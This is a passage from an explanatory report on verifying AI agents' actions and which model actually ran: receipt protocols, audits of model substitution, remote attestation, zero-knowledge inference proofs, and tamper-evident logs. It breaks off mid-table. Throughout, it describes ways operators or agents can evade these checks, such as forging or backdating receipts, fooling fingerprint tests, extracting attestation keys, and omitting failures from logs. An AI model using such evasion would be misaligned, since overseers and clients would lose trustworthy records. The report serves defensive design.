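Figuera tested Sello on an Apple M2 laptop. A signed, encrypted receipt took up 467 bytes, whatever the size of the input and output. In runs of 1,000 receipts, the median time was about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and about 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. Receipts for 200 lookups would therefore take up about 93 kilobytes, and the database would need less than a tenth of a second to create them.

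The tests used a mock log inside the same program, so they don't include the time to send a receipt over a network or have a real log add it. Figuera suggests that services reply to the agent first and submit the receipt afterwards. The measurements show that the cryptography takes little time, but they don't show how a working system would perform.

Figuera admits that no service had adopted Sello and that services had no reason to. A law could require such receipts, owners might pay more to services that issue them, or payment systems could pay a service only after it issues a receipt. The last option looks the most practical for agents that buy data and computing by the call, since the service already has to deal with the payment system.

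Figuera also compares Sello with seven rival systems on four properties: the receiving service signs, it encrypts to a key from the token, a public log with independent witnesses holds the receipts, and the owner can find them there. Sello has all four, and only one rival fully has any of them. But Figuera chose the properties and did the scoring, and some rivals were designed for different purposes. The table also marks the rival Signet as lacking the first property, which is hard to reconcile with Figuera's description of a version of Signet in which the receiving server signs its responses with its own key.

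### How Sello can fail

An agent can avoid leaving receipts by working on its own machine or by using services that don't issue them. Its owner then can't tell whether it did nothing or acted without leaving receipts. Figuera suggests that designated services could send signed "heartbeats" at fixed intervals, so that a gap would reveal interference. Nobody has built this, and a host could block the heartbeats too. Owners could also compare receipts with the agent's own log and investigate any call that appears in only one of them, but this would be useful only if most services issued receipts.

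A service can collude with the operator and sign for calls that never happened. Figuera replies that a real job usually involves several services, so a reader should suspect a job that only one of them recorded. This precaution is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the calls happened. It assumes that at least one of the services is honest, and an operator can set up several services as easily as several reviewers.

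Services can also replay a genuine event by encrypting and signing it again. The new receipt looks different because the encryption adds fresh randomness. Figuera's rule is to count two receipts as one event if they have the same service key, token, action, hashes and time to the second. This catches simple copies, but the service can evade the rule by changing the time by a second, since it writes the time itself. The rule would also merge two genuine identical lookups made within the same second. If the client chose a random number for each order, a reader could count every order once, unless the client was part of the fraud. Farley's format allows such a number but doesn't require it.

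Someone who steals a service's signing key can forge receipts and backdate them. Suppose a thief copies the database's key on 3 March, and the database revokes it on 10 March. On 12 March the thief signs a receipt dated 1 February. The signature is valid, and the stated date is earlier than the theft. Sello uses the time the log added the entry instead of the stated date, so a reader rejects the receipt because it was logged after the revocation. Genuine receipts logged before 10 March remain valid.

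Forgeries that entered the log between 3 and 10 March also remain valid. The database could move the revocation date back to 3 March, but this would also invalidate a week of genuine receipts. A revocation can take up to another 24 hours to reach owners, because they may rely on a saved copy of the key registry for that long. Still, the log's timestamp is much more reliable than the signer's. Using it also addresses the earlier problem of a thief who steals an agent's key and backdates records to before the theft.

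Owners can also lose keys. If the customs firm lost its private key, it could never read its past receipts, and Sello has no way to recover the key.

### From the owner's records to a public reputation

Sello protects an owner from an agent or host that misbehaves. An owner checking its own agent has no reason to forge receipts or leave out bad ones. But a firm that sells its agent's work to strangers has a reason to do both, and often runs the agent itself. Before the importer could use Sello receipts as evidence of reputation, the design would also have to protect the importer from the owner.

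The importer would first need to read the receipts. The customs firm could decrypt one and send the text, but the database signed the encrypted version, so the text alone wouldn't prove what the receipt contained. Sending the private key would prove it, but would also expose every other client's receipts. Figuera suggests that services could encrypt receipts to a regulator as well as the owner. They could also encrypt receipts to a buyer, but only if they knew who the buyer was before the call.

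An optional part of Farley's format suits unknown buyers better. It hashes each chosen field with its own random salt, and the signer signs one hash that covers them all. The firm could then reveal the action, status and time of a lookup, and prove that they came from the signed receipt, without revealing the product.

The receipts would also have to identify the agent across jobs. Sello derives the agent's identifier from its token, so the identifier changes with each new token, and a reader can't tell that the old and new identifiers belong to the same agent. The token's issuer could solve this by including the agent's long-term public key and the agent's version in the token, and the service would copy them into each receipt. Readers could then also separate the work of different versions.

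Even then, the firm could show only the receipts from its best jobs. The importer would need a way to find every token the agent had used and every receipt issued under each one. Sello doesn't provide this, and its search can't prove that a log has returned all matching entries.

Finally, the importer would have to decide whose signatures to count. Sello's registry links keys to services, but a listed service may still belong to the customs firm. Farley's draft has a trust level for agents that have built up a record of receipts, including receipts for respecting restrictions. An operator could earn receipts of that kind by having its agent request forbidden actions and its own gateway refuse them. The importer can avoid this by counting only receipts from signers it already has reason to trust, such as a tariff database that its own broker uses.

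## Proving which program or model ran

A receipt from the tariff database shows that the customs agent looked up a ceramic knife, but not which model processed the reply and chose the tariff code. The importer has to trust the operator about that, and an operator that rents its model has to trust its supplier. Both the operator and the supplier can save money by running a cheaper model than the one they charge for.

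Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, call this model substitution. The substitute may be a smaller model, a model from another company, or a quantised copy of the right model, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. A provider can make substitution hard to detect by sending only some requests to the cheaper model, or by recognising well-known test questions and sending those to the right model.

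### An audit of 24 endpoints

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they get it. They identified 17 such services, which 187 research papers had used. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three popular services (24 endpoints) and compared them with the official versions.

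One test used LLMmap, a program that sends a model a set of questions and compares its replies with those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. Three more matched the right model, but poorly. To measure LLMmap's errors, the researchers set up six endpoints running known models. LLMmap wrongly flagged the advertised model 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. At a 3% false alarm rate, 24 endpoints running the advertised models would produce less than one false alarm on average, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11 mismatches.

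The mismatches are harder to interpret. Some look like cost-cutting, such as a model sold as GPT-4o-mini that most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. But in four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched the small open model GLM-4-9B, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small should have done much worse, so LLMmap may have correctly detected a difference but misidentified the replacement. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as evidence of substitution, not proof, and don't claim to know the sellers' intentions.

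An endpoint can pass the fingerprint test and still give bad answers. All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right model, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% for the official version. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. The audit covered only these three resellers, so it doesn't show how common substitution is elsewhere, or whether official providers do it.

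### What text alone can reveal

Quantised copies of a model are especially hard to detect from their replies. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell them from the originals, but accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than chance. Asking the model its name doesn't help much, since the provider can instruct it to give a false one.

Substitution is even harder to detect when the substitute answers only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which can make all replies more or less surprising, so the method adjusts for that shift before counting the replies that are still unusually surprising. The company tested it on 200 requests at a time, with a substitute answering about one in ten. In 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings, it detected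 the substitution at least 69% of the time, but it never did in one combination where the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model. On each of 26 honest endpoints, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time.

Such an audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges, but the auditor needs the advertised model's weights, so the method doesn't work for closed models. A determined provider may also be able to fool fingerprint tests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites a study in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. An honest operator can't use these tests to prove its honesty, because passing shows only that the tests detected nothing wrong.

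### Remote attestation

An operator can offer more direct evidence if its hardware reports which software is running. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs inside it. In remote attestation, that hardware signs a report of the software it loaded there.

The IETF's *RFC 9334* gives standard names to the parties involved. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier judges that evidence, and the relying party uses the verdict. For the customs job, the attester would be the operator's server, the relying party would be the importer, and the verifier could be a specialist the importer trusts.

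1. As the server loads the agent's software, the hardware hashes it. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and the random number with a key that should never leave the chip. Because the number is new, the operator can't pass off an old report as a current one.
4. The verifier checks that the key belongs to a genuine chip, using statements signed by the chip maker. It then compares the measurement with reference values, the hashes of software that it already accepts.
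5. The verifier sends its verdict to the importer, which decides what to do. The importer might accept the result for a shipment of toys but want more evidence for chemicals.

If the operator supplies a reference hash without the source code, a matching measurement shows the importer that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does. If the operator also publishes the code and build instructions, anyone can rebuild the program and check whether its hash matches.

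### Linking the answer to the program

The report shows that an approved program is running somewhere, but not that the program produced the importer's file. An operator could run the approved program on one server to answer the verifier's challenges and do the customs work on a cheaper server.

To prevent this, the approved program can create a key pair inside the TEE when it starts. The hardware includes a hash of the public key in its signed report. The program then uses the private key to sign each answer along with a hash of the request. If the private key stays inside the TEE, only the approved program could have signed the answer.

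*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) ties the report to the client's encrypted connection instead. The signed report includes a hash of a value that the server creates for that connection, so it fails the check on any other connection. This protects the client during the session, but showing the answer to someone else later requires a signature on the answer itself.

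The measurement covers what the hardware loaded at the start. Much of what determines an agent's answer arrives later:

- The client's prompt and the operator's private instructions may differ for every job. The program can sign hashes of them, which show whether they changed but not whether they were sensible.
- Retrieved documents may be wrong or out of date. An approved program that reads last year's customs tariff can return last year's code.
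- External tools run on other machines. The tariff database would need its own attestation to show which software it ran.
- The model's weights may be too large to include in the initial software. If the program loads them later, it has to hash them itself and include that hash in what it signs.

The report gives no assurance of quality, even for the software it covers. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) states that attestation proves "what code was loaded, not that the code is correct".

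### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses remote attestation to link a model's test score to its later answers. Its design doesn't require the model's owner to reveal the weights or the auditor to reveal the test questions.

A TEE starts with a publicly known program and creates an encryption key. The owner and the auditor check its attestation, then send it the encrypted model and test. The program hashes both, runs the test, and publishes the score with a signed report linking it to the hashes. A customer can later send a prompt to a model running in a TEE, which first checks that the model's hash matches the audited one. Each reply comes with a new attestation covering the model, the prompt, the reply and the test score.

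The importer could use this design to retest the agent after a model change, because the operator couldn't read the test jobs in advance or send them to the old model. But if the agent queried an outside database during the test, those queries could reveal some of the questions.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors (CPUs). They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks through a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the results with those from the same compressed model on an unprotected CPU and a more precise version on a graphics processor (GPU).

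| | Protected CPU | Unprotected CPU | Unprotected GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Running the work on a protected CPU cost about 2.2 times as much as on an unprotected one, and about 48 times as much as on a GPU. The paper's abstract gives the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this ratio matches the unprotected CPU. Most of the gap between the protected CPU and the GPU comes from using a CPU, so a GPU that supports TEEs should reduce it. Schnabl and colleagues think the overhead could fall to about five times, but they haven't built that version.

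### Stolen attestation keys

A verifier can trust a report only if the chip's signing key is still secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, which showed that an attacker could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD server chips. According to The Hacker News (2025), these included attestation keys from fully updated machines with trusted status. Anybody with such a key can forge a valid report naming any software. The researchers also used the stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's protection for GPUs, so an operator could run an AI model without that protection while appearing to use it.

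The attack required equipment costing less than $1,000 and physical access to the machine. Two other attacks published a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, also required physical access but worked on machines with an older type of memory.

Neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix for TEE.fail, according to SC Media. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that both companies' security advisories exclude this kind of physical attack from what their products protect against. *AMD SEV-SNP* defends this exclusion, arguing that the attacks confirm the limits of the protection. It adds that AMD's current firmware checks for a related attack each time the machine starts. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says a fix would require changing the processor's memory encryption hardware, so a software update can't provide one.

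Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a company that rents protected servers from a large cloud provider, since the provider has little to gain by attacking its own machines. It is less reasonable for reputation, because the customs agent's operator would benefit from a false report and may keep the server in its own office. Schnabl and colleagues, writing before TEE.fail, relied on memory encryption to stop physical attackers, and they name Intel and AMD chips as alternatives to Nitro. The later attacks undermine that protection on those chips.

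An ordinary attestation report doesn't show where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* would combine the report with a statement signed by the cloud provider, so that a verifier could confirm the machine is in the provider's data centre. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate project from *Attestable Audits*, recommends that a neutral third party host the machine. The importer should therefore ask who hosts the server as well as what software it runs.

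*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, so a guarded building isn't enough to protect those chips. A verifier also needs to know the processor model and keep up with newly published attacks.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A provider can avoid relying on a chip maker by proving the computation mathematically. It publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then supplies with each reply a proof that the committed model produces that reply from the given prompt. The proof is zero-knowledge if the client learns nothing about the weights except that this claim is true. A client can check the proof without the weights and without running the model.

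To make such a proof, the provider translates the model's calculations into equations between whole numbers and commits to the intermediate results. The verifier combines the equations using random numbers and checks the combination, which would almost certainly fail if the provider had changed even one result. This check takes much less computation than repeating the model's calculations, but the provider has to process every step in a far more cumbersome form.

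Proofs take a lot of computation because they require so many equations. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) estimates that a straightforward proof for GPT-2 Small, a model with only 124 million parameters, needs more than a billion equations. For a model with 32 billion parameters and a text of 16,384 tokens, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 600 billion committed numbers and about 700 billion table lookups, which replace functions that are awkward to write as equations.

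Proofs have nonetheless become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds to create a commitment. FlashProve, from Anthropic and its collaborators, and Sable, from Solberg of MoonMath.ai, handle larger models. Both were published in November 2026.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them used for each token | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters, all used for each token |
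| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or about 44 per second |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens, in 398 seconds |
| GPU time compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | About 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | About 19 seconds on one core |
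| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), except the length limit, which comes from Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve runs the largest model at the highest speed, while Sable handles much longer texts and uses twice as many parameters per token. The overheads aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic measured FlashProve against a widely used program for running models and Solberg measured Sable against his own. FlashProve processes requests in batches of 24, so a full batch takes nearly four minutes.

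Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. If the customs agent needed one for each of its 200 products, the proofs would cost $12.80 out of a $20 fee. The importer would receive 28 GB of proofs and need about an hour to check them on one processor core. That is too much for routine work but would be affordable for a few valuable jobs.

### What these proofs cover

FlashProve and Sable both produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while providers normally use floating-point numbers, which computers round after each step. The two versions can choose different words. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of the 192 ordinary replies researchers checked matched the first choice of FlashProve's whole-number version at every position. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original's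 first choice at 86.3% of positions.

An honest provider may therefore be unable to prove an ordinary reply. It has to give customers the whole-number version of the model instead, which may be slightly worse. Solberg found that the whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

A client also must know which parts of the reply the proof covers. In FlashProve's main benchmark, each proof checked only one token. According to Ticong, checking the whole reply added no measurable time, but Solberg points out that this option uses a looser test. He adds that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, the usual way a model picks among likely words, and that a provider could cut a reply short without failing the check. Sable's proofs cover every token, the sampling and the point where the reply ends.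 Solberg is promoting a rival system, but Infobae also lists the lack of sampling among FlashProve's limits.

Sable's main weakness for commercial models is that each proof reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak the weights, so he recommends the current version only for open-weight models.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove replies computed with ordinary floating-point arithmetic by checking random parts of the calculation and allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the tokens and pass every time. Song argues that common ways of saving money, such as using a smaller model for the whole reply, change far more than that. Lowering the share that can go undetected to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much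 work. The method is at an early stage, and one proof took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

### Running the model again

If the customs agent uses an open-weight model, an auditor can run the same model on the same request and compare the results. The auditor needs the complete prompt, including the operator's private instructions. It also needs the random seed, the number that determines how the model chooses among likely words.

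Even with all of these, two honest runs can differ slightly because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 + 4 first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits, but they add far more numbers, in an order that can depend on the software and on how many requests they process together. The difference is usually tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and every later word may then change too.

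An auditor that required identical text would therefore accuse honest operators. *TOPLOC* (2025) compares the model's internal calculations instead. As the model runs, the operator saves a compact fingerprint of its activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. The auditor recalculates the activations from the prompt and the reply, and accepts small differences. In its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, and raised no false alarms, though it could still make errors in use. The fingerprints took up less than a thousandth of the space needed for the full activations, and checking was much faster than generating the reply. *DiFR* also tries to verify replies despite numerical differences, by comparing them with a second run from the same seed.

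*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check a model run without repeating the whole calculation. The operator commits to all the activations and reveals only those needed to check a sampled path through the model. On Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388.3 seconds to prove the full calculation. A client could check the sample in about 12 milliseconds. This evidence is weaker than a full proof because a sample can miss a change elsewhere in the calculation.

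An auditor doesn't need to check every job either. The operator would publish a fingerprint for each job, and the auditor would then choose 30 at random to check. If the operator had used a cheaper model for 10% of its jobs, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be 1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 96%. The auditor must choose after the operator publishes the fingerprints, because otherwise the operator could use the right model just for the jobs it expected the auditor to check.

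Most clients can't use this approach with closed models because they don't have the weights. The company that owns the weights could run the check or give an auditor access, but the importer would then have to trust the company or the auditor.

### Proving what a website answered

The tariff database's provider may refuse to sign receipts, because services had no reason to adopt Figuera's Sello protocol. Even without the provider's cooperation, the agent's operator can sometimes prove what the database returned.

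Secure websites use TLS, a protocol that lets a client check the server's identity and encrypts what the two exchange. But a saved TLS session doesn't prove to an outsider what the server sent. The client and server share the keys that protect the data, so the client could forge a reply.

A web-session proof solves this by adding a third party, often called a notary. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes the process for software agents. The agent and the notary together act as the client in a TLS session with the database, and neither can complete it alone. The agent can't forge the reply because it never holds the full key during the session. Of the two, only the agent can read the reply. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the exchange, and the agent can later reveal selected parts to the importer.

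The agent could prove, without revealing its account details, that a server with a valid certificate for the database's domain returned a particular code for a ceramic knife. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) traces the method to a design called DECO and describes TLSNotary, an implementation from the Ethereum Foundation. According to the paper, such methods are best suited to fairly simple statements, such as a person's age or credit status. Companies often call them "zkTLS", but some products sold under that name use a TEE and contain no zero-knowledge proof.

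If the agent and the notary work together, they can invent a session, so the operator mustn't control the notary. The importer could choose the notary or require proofs from several. An operator can also repeat a query until it gets a reply it likes and show only that session. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the database's answer was correct.

Web-session proofs could also help guard against model substitution. An operator that claims to rent a model from a particular AI company can use one to prove that the reply came from that company's official server. This rules out a shadow API for that reply, but the importer still has to trust the company to run the model it names.

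### Choosing a method

These methods all show that a computation or an exchange took place, not that its result is right. If the model mistakes the ceramic knife for a steel one, the TEE can still correctly report which program ran, the zero-knowledge proof can still be valid, and a second run can return the same wrong code.

The importer can choose a method based on what it doubts. If it suspects that the agent invented its lookups, web-session proofs would be enough. If it suspects that the operator has switched to a cheaper open-weight model, occasional re-runs by an auditor would take much less computation than proving every reply.

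| Method | What it establishes | What the relying party must trust | Cost | Suitable job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | A program with this measurement ran in a TEE and, if it signs its answers, produced this one | The chip maker, the security of its keys, the machine's host and the source of the reference values | 2.2 times an unprotected CPU in *Attestable Audits* | Regular or confidential work on a server hosted by a neutral company |
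| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | The committed model produces the covered part of this reply from this prompt | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | About 72 to 94 times the GPU time in FlashProve | A few high-stakes replies from a closed model |
| Re-execution or activation fingerprint | The reply is consistent with this model, prompt and seed, within a tolerance | The auditor and the measured error rates | Access to the weights and computing time for each check | Random checks on an agent that uses an open-weight model |
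| Web-session proof | A server with a valid certificate for this domain returned this answer | The notary, the certificate system and the server's own answer | A notary must take part in each session | Lookups from a service that doesn't sign receipts |

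## Keeping a log that cannot be quietly edited, and tracing results to their sources

Suppose the customs agent's operator has a signed receipt or a proof for every job. The operator still stores these records, so it can delete the ones for jobs that went badly before the importer asks to see them. The importer needs a log in which outsiders can detect such changes.

### From a plain file to a hash chain

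The simplest log is a text file that the agent adds a line to after each job. The operator can edit any line, and later readers cannot tell.

In a hash chain, each new record includes the hash of the record before it. If the operator changes the result of job 40 from "rejected" to "accepted", the hash of record 40 no longer matches the one stored in record 41. The operator can update record 41 to match, but then it has to update every later record too. A computer can do this in moments, so the chain is useful only if somebody else has kept a recent hash. An importer that saved the hash of record 100 would find that the rewritten record 100 has a different hash.

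A saved hash also lets a reader detect when an operator has cut off the end of the log. If the operator deletes records 91 to 100, the first 90 still form a valid chain. *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), a draft that the IETF hosts but hasn't endorsed, notes that a reader can detect such a cut only with information from outside the file.

Long chains are slow to check. To show that record 40 belongs to a chain of a million records, the operator has to supply nearly all the others.

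### A Merkle tree with eight entries

A Merkle tree makes this proof much shorter. Suppose the log holds eight job records. Its operator hashes each record to get h1 to h8, then hashes those in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, is left. The root depends on all eight records.

```
                  root
             /            \
        h1234              h5678
       /     \            /     \
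     h12     h34        h56     h78
     / \     / \        / \     / \
   h1   h2 h3   h4    h5   h6 h7   h8
```

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the record and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The importer then takes four steps.

1. Hash record 3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Hash h1234 with h5678, and compare the result with the published root.

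This is called an inclusion proof. The operator can't construct one for an invented record, because it can't feasibly find hashes that lead from that record to the same root. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. With a million entries, a proof needs 20 hashes, since 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576, and these take up 640 bytes.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies this kind of tree for public logs of the certificates that identify secure websites. It adds a byte with value 0 before an entry, or a byte with value 1 before a pair of hashes, and then hashes the result. Without these bytes, an operator could present h3 and h4, joined together, as a log entry, because hashing them would give h34 and the rest of the proof would work.

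### Proving that the log has only grown

A log of this kind periodically publishes a signed statement of its size and root. Suppose the importer saved the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. A consistency proof shows that the first six entries haven't changed.

The root of the six-entry tree was the hash of h1234 and h56. The operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The importer hashes the first two together and checks that the result matches the root it saved. It then hashes h56 with h78 to get h5678, hashes h1234 with h5678, and checks that the result matches the new root. Both roots depend on the same h1234 and h56, so the operator can't have altered, removed or reordered the first six records. For a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

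When a Certificate Transparency log accepts a submission, it returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed period. Anyone with that promise can later request an inclusion proof, and if the log can't provide one, the promise is signed evidence against it. The log may also keep serving a root as old as that period. Laurie and colleagues therefore calculate that a bad certificate could be in use for up to twice the period before anyone could find it. Likewise, a failed job could stay hidden for up to two days in an agent log with a 24-hour period, even if the log followed its rules.

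### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator can keep two logs. For example, it might show an auditor a tree that includes 30 failed jobs and the importer a tree without them. Each tree has its own root and only grows, so both readers' checks succeed. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues call this equivocation in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, and others call it a split view.

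The two readers could expose the operator by comparing roots, because its signatures on different roots for the same number of entries would prove the deception. But an importer and an auditor who have never met are unlikely to compare roots. Laurie and colleagues left such exchanges between readers, known as gossip, to future research, and concluded that readers had to treat each log as a trusted third party.

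A witness compares a log's roots on behalf of readers. It keeps the last root it signed for that log and countersigns a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. Figuera traces the idea to CoSi, a 2016 protocol.

The more signatures readers require, the more dishonest witnesses an operator needs to get two conflicting roots accepted. Suppose there are n witnesses and readers require k signatures on a root. The operator then needs 2k signatures for the two roots. Each honest witness will sign only one root, while a dishonest one will sign both, so at least 2k − n witnesses must be dishonest. With five witnesses, one dishonest witness is enough if readers require three signatures, and three are needed if readers require four. The calculation assumes that the witnesses are independent, but an operator could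 set up several of its own.

Writing each root to a blockchain has a similar effect, because every reader then sees the same root. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes this for marketplaces of software agents, because signatures alone don't stop a log's operator from selectively deleting entries. The design is still a concept. It stores the bulky evidence elsewhere and puts commitments to it on the blockchain. Readers can use a commitment to check the evidence, but not to recover it if the operator deletes it.

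### The failures that aren't in the log

Suppose the importer finds 127 sessions by the customs agent in a well-witnessed log, and 119 of them succeeded, a success rate of 94%. If the operator left out 30 failures, the agent actually succeeded in 119 of 157 sessions, or 76%, but all 127 inclusion proofs would still be valid. Omitting six failures would be enough to hide a true rate below 90%. The usual margin of error for 127 sessions, about four percentage points either way, accounts for chance but not for omissions.

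Some failures may be in the log but missing from the search results. Figuera notes that if a log returns only ten of twenty receipts, those ten still pass every check. This can happen without dishonesty, because a log's search index may be incomplete. Rekor, the public log that Figuera chose for Sello, may not support searches by the field that Sello's owners need. The importer may also search one log when some of the records are in another.

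Other failures may never have reached the log. *Disclosure Evidence* gives the example of a client that reaches a data source without passing through the gateway that issues receipts. Hash chains reveal when someone removes a record, but not when an event was never recorded.

#### Recording jobs before their outcome

An operator can't leave out failures selectively if it has to log each job before it knows the result. The agent would log the job's number, the client and the deadline, then add the outcome later. A reader would count any job without an outcome as a failure, as with forecasts that an agent never reveals. In the example, the log would contain 157 starts and 127 outcomes, so the importer would calculate the correct rate of 76%.

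Similarly, in Certificate Transparency, a certificate authority can log a certificate before issuing it, and its signature on that entry counts as a binding intention to issue. The authority is accountable for a wrong entry even if it never issues the certificate.

Unless someone requires the operator to log the start of a job before doing it, the operator can do the job first and log the start only if it goes well. The importer could refuse to send its product list until it gets an inclusion proof for the start. Laurie and colleagues relied on similar pressure on certificate authorities, which would have to log their certificates once browsers refused unlogged ones.

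If records are numbered consecutively, a missing one leaves a visible gap, as with invoices. *VTL* (2026), an Internet-Draft about measurements from devices, groups records into numbered segments and requires an outside timestamp. But an operator can still hide its failures without leaving gaps by numbering only its successes. It's safer for a marketplace to number orders as clients place them.

Numbering the orders doesn't reveal whether the latest ones are missing, so the agent could also log a heartbeat every hour, like those Figuera suggests for services, and include the total number of orders so far. But if the operator supplies the total, the operator can sign a false one.

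#### Comparing the log with other records

Records kept by the services the agent used can reveal sessions missing from its log. Suppose the agent looks up 200 products in every session, and the tariff database reports 31,400 lookups under the agent's key. The 127 logged sessions account for only 25,400. The other 6,000 could have come from 30 missing sessions, but tests and repeated lookups could also explain some of the difference, so the importer should ask about it before concluding that the operator cheated.

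*Disclosure Evidence* proposes a formal version of this comparison, in which the data source counts requests over a period and a reader compares the count with the gateway's receipts. A counter that restarts during the period makes the comparison fail, so an operator can't use a reset to get a clean report. The main weakness is that the same company often runs both the gateway and the data source. The gateway's operator also writes the rules for matching requests to receipts, and can write them to exclude inconvenient activity. To address this, the draft makes those rules and exclusions visible to readers.

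#### Reading everything

A reader that doesn't trust a log's search function can download the whole log. In Certificate Transparency, programs called monitors inspect every new entry, and those that keep a full copy recalculate the root from it. If the log withheld an entry, the result won't match the root the log published. At Sello's 467 bytes per receipt, a log of 100 million receipts would be about 47 GB, which is manageable for a monitoring company but excessive for an importer placing a $20 order.

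Figuera suggests an alternative that takes fewer resources, in which the log signs a statement that its answer includes every matching entry up to a given log size. If the statement is false, a monitor with a full copy of the log could prove it. Figuera also suggests sending each receipt to several independent logs, so that no single log can hide it.

| Remedy | Reveals entries missing from search results | Reveals failures never logged | Whose help it needs |
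|---|---|---|---|
| Logging each job before it starts | If the outcome is missing but the start isn't | Yes, if clients insist on it | Clients |
| Consecutive numbers | Yes, except at the end of the series | Only if somebody else assigns them in advance | A marketplace |
| Heartbeats with a running total | Yes, if the total is honest | Only if the total includes them | Whoever counts the orders |
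| Matching with other parties' records | Yes | Yes, where the job left a trace elsewhere | Services, marketplaces or payment systems |
| Scanning the whole log | Yes | No | A monitor |
| Several logs | Yes, unless all of them withhold the entry | No | Several log operators |

For the customs agent, the best combination would be for a marketplace to number each order and log it before the agent starts. The operator could then hide a failure only by taking the job outside the marketplace or by persuading the marketplace to help. Even a complete log covers only one identity, and the operator may have others.

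### Tracing one wrong answer

A complete log shows that the agent gave a wrong code, but not where the mistake came from. To trace the mistake, the importer needs the code's provenance, which is the recorded chain from the code back to the data, tools, models and people that produced it.

PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), represents provenance as a graph with three kinds of node. Entities are pieces of data, such as a file or a reply. Activities are the steps that use or produce data. Agents are the people, organisations and programs responsible for the data and steps, so the term covers more than software agents. Links between nodes record, for example, that a lookup used a product description and generated a reply. PROV-AGENT, a 2025 extension, applies the same structure to AI agents' prompts, model responses and tool calls.

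Suppose the importer's broker rejects the code for a ceramic knife. The importer can follow the graph backwards:

| Data | Activity that produced it | Responsible party |
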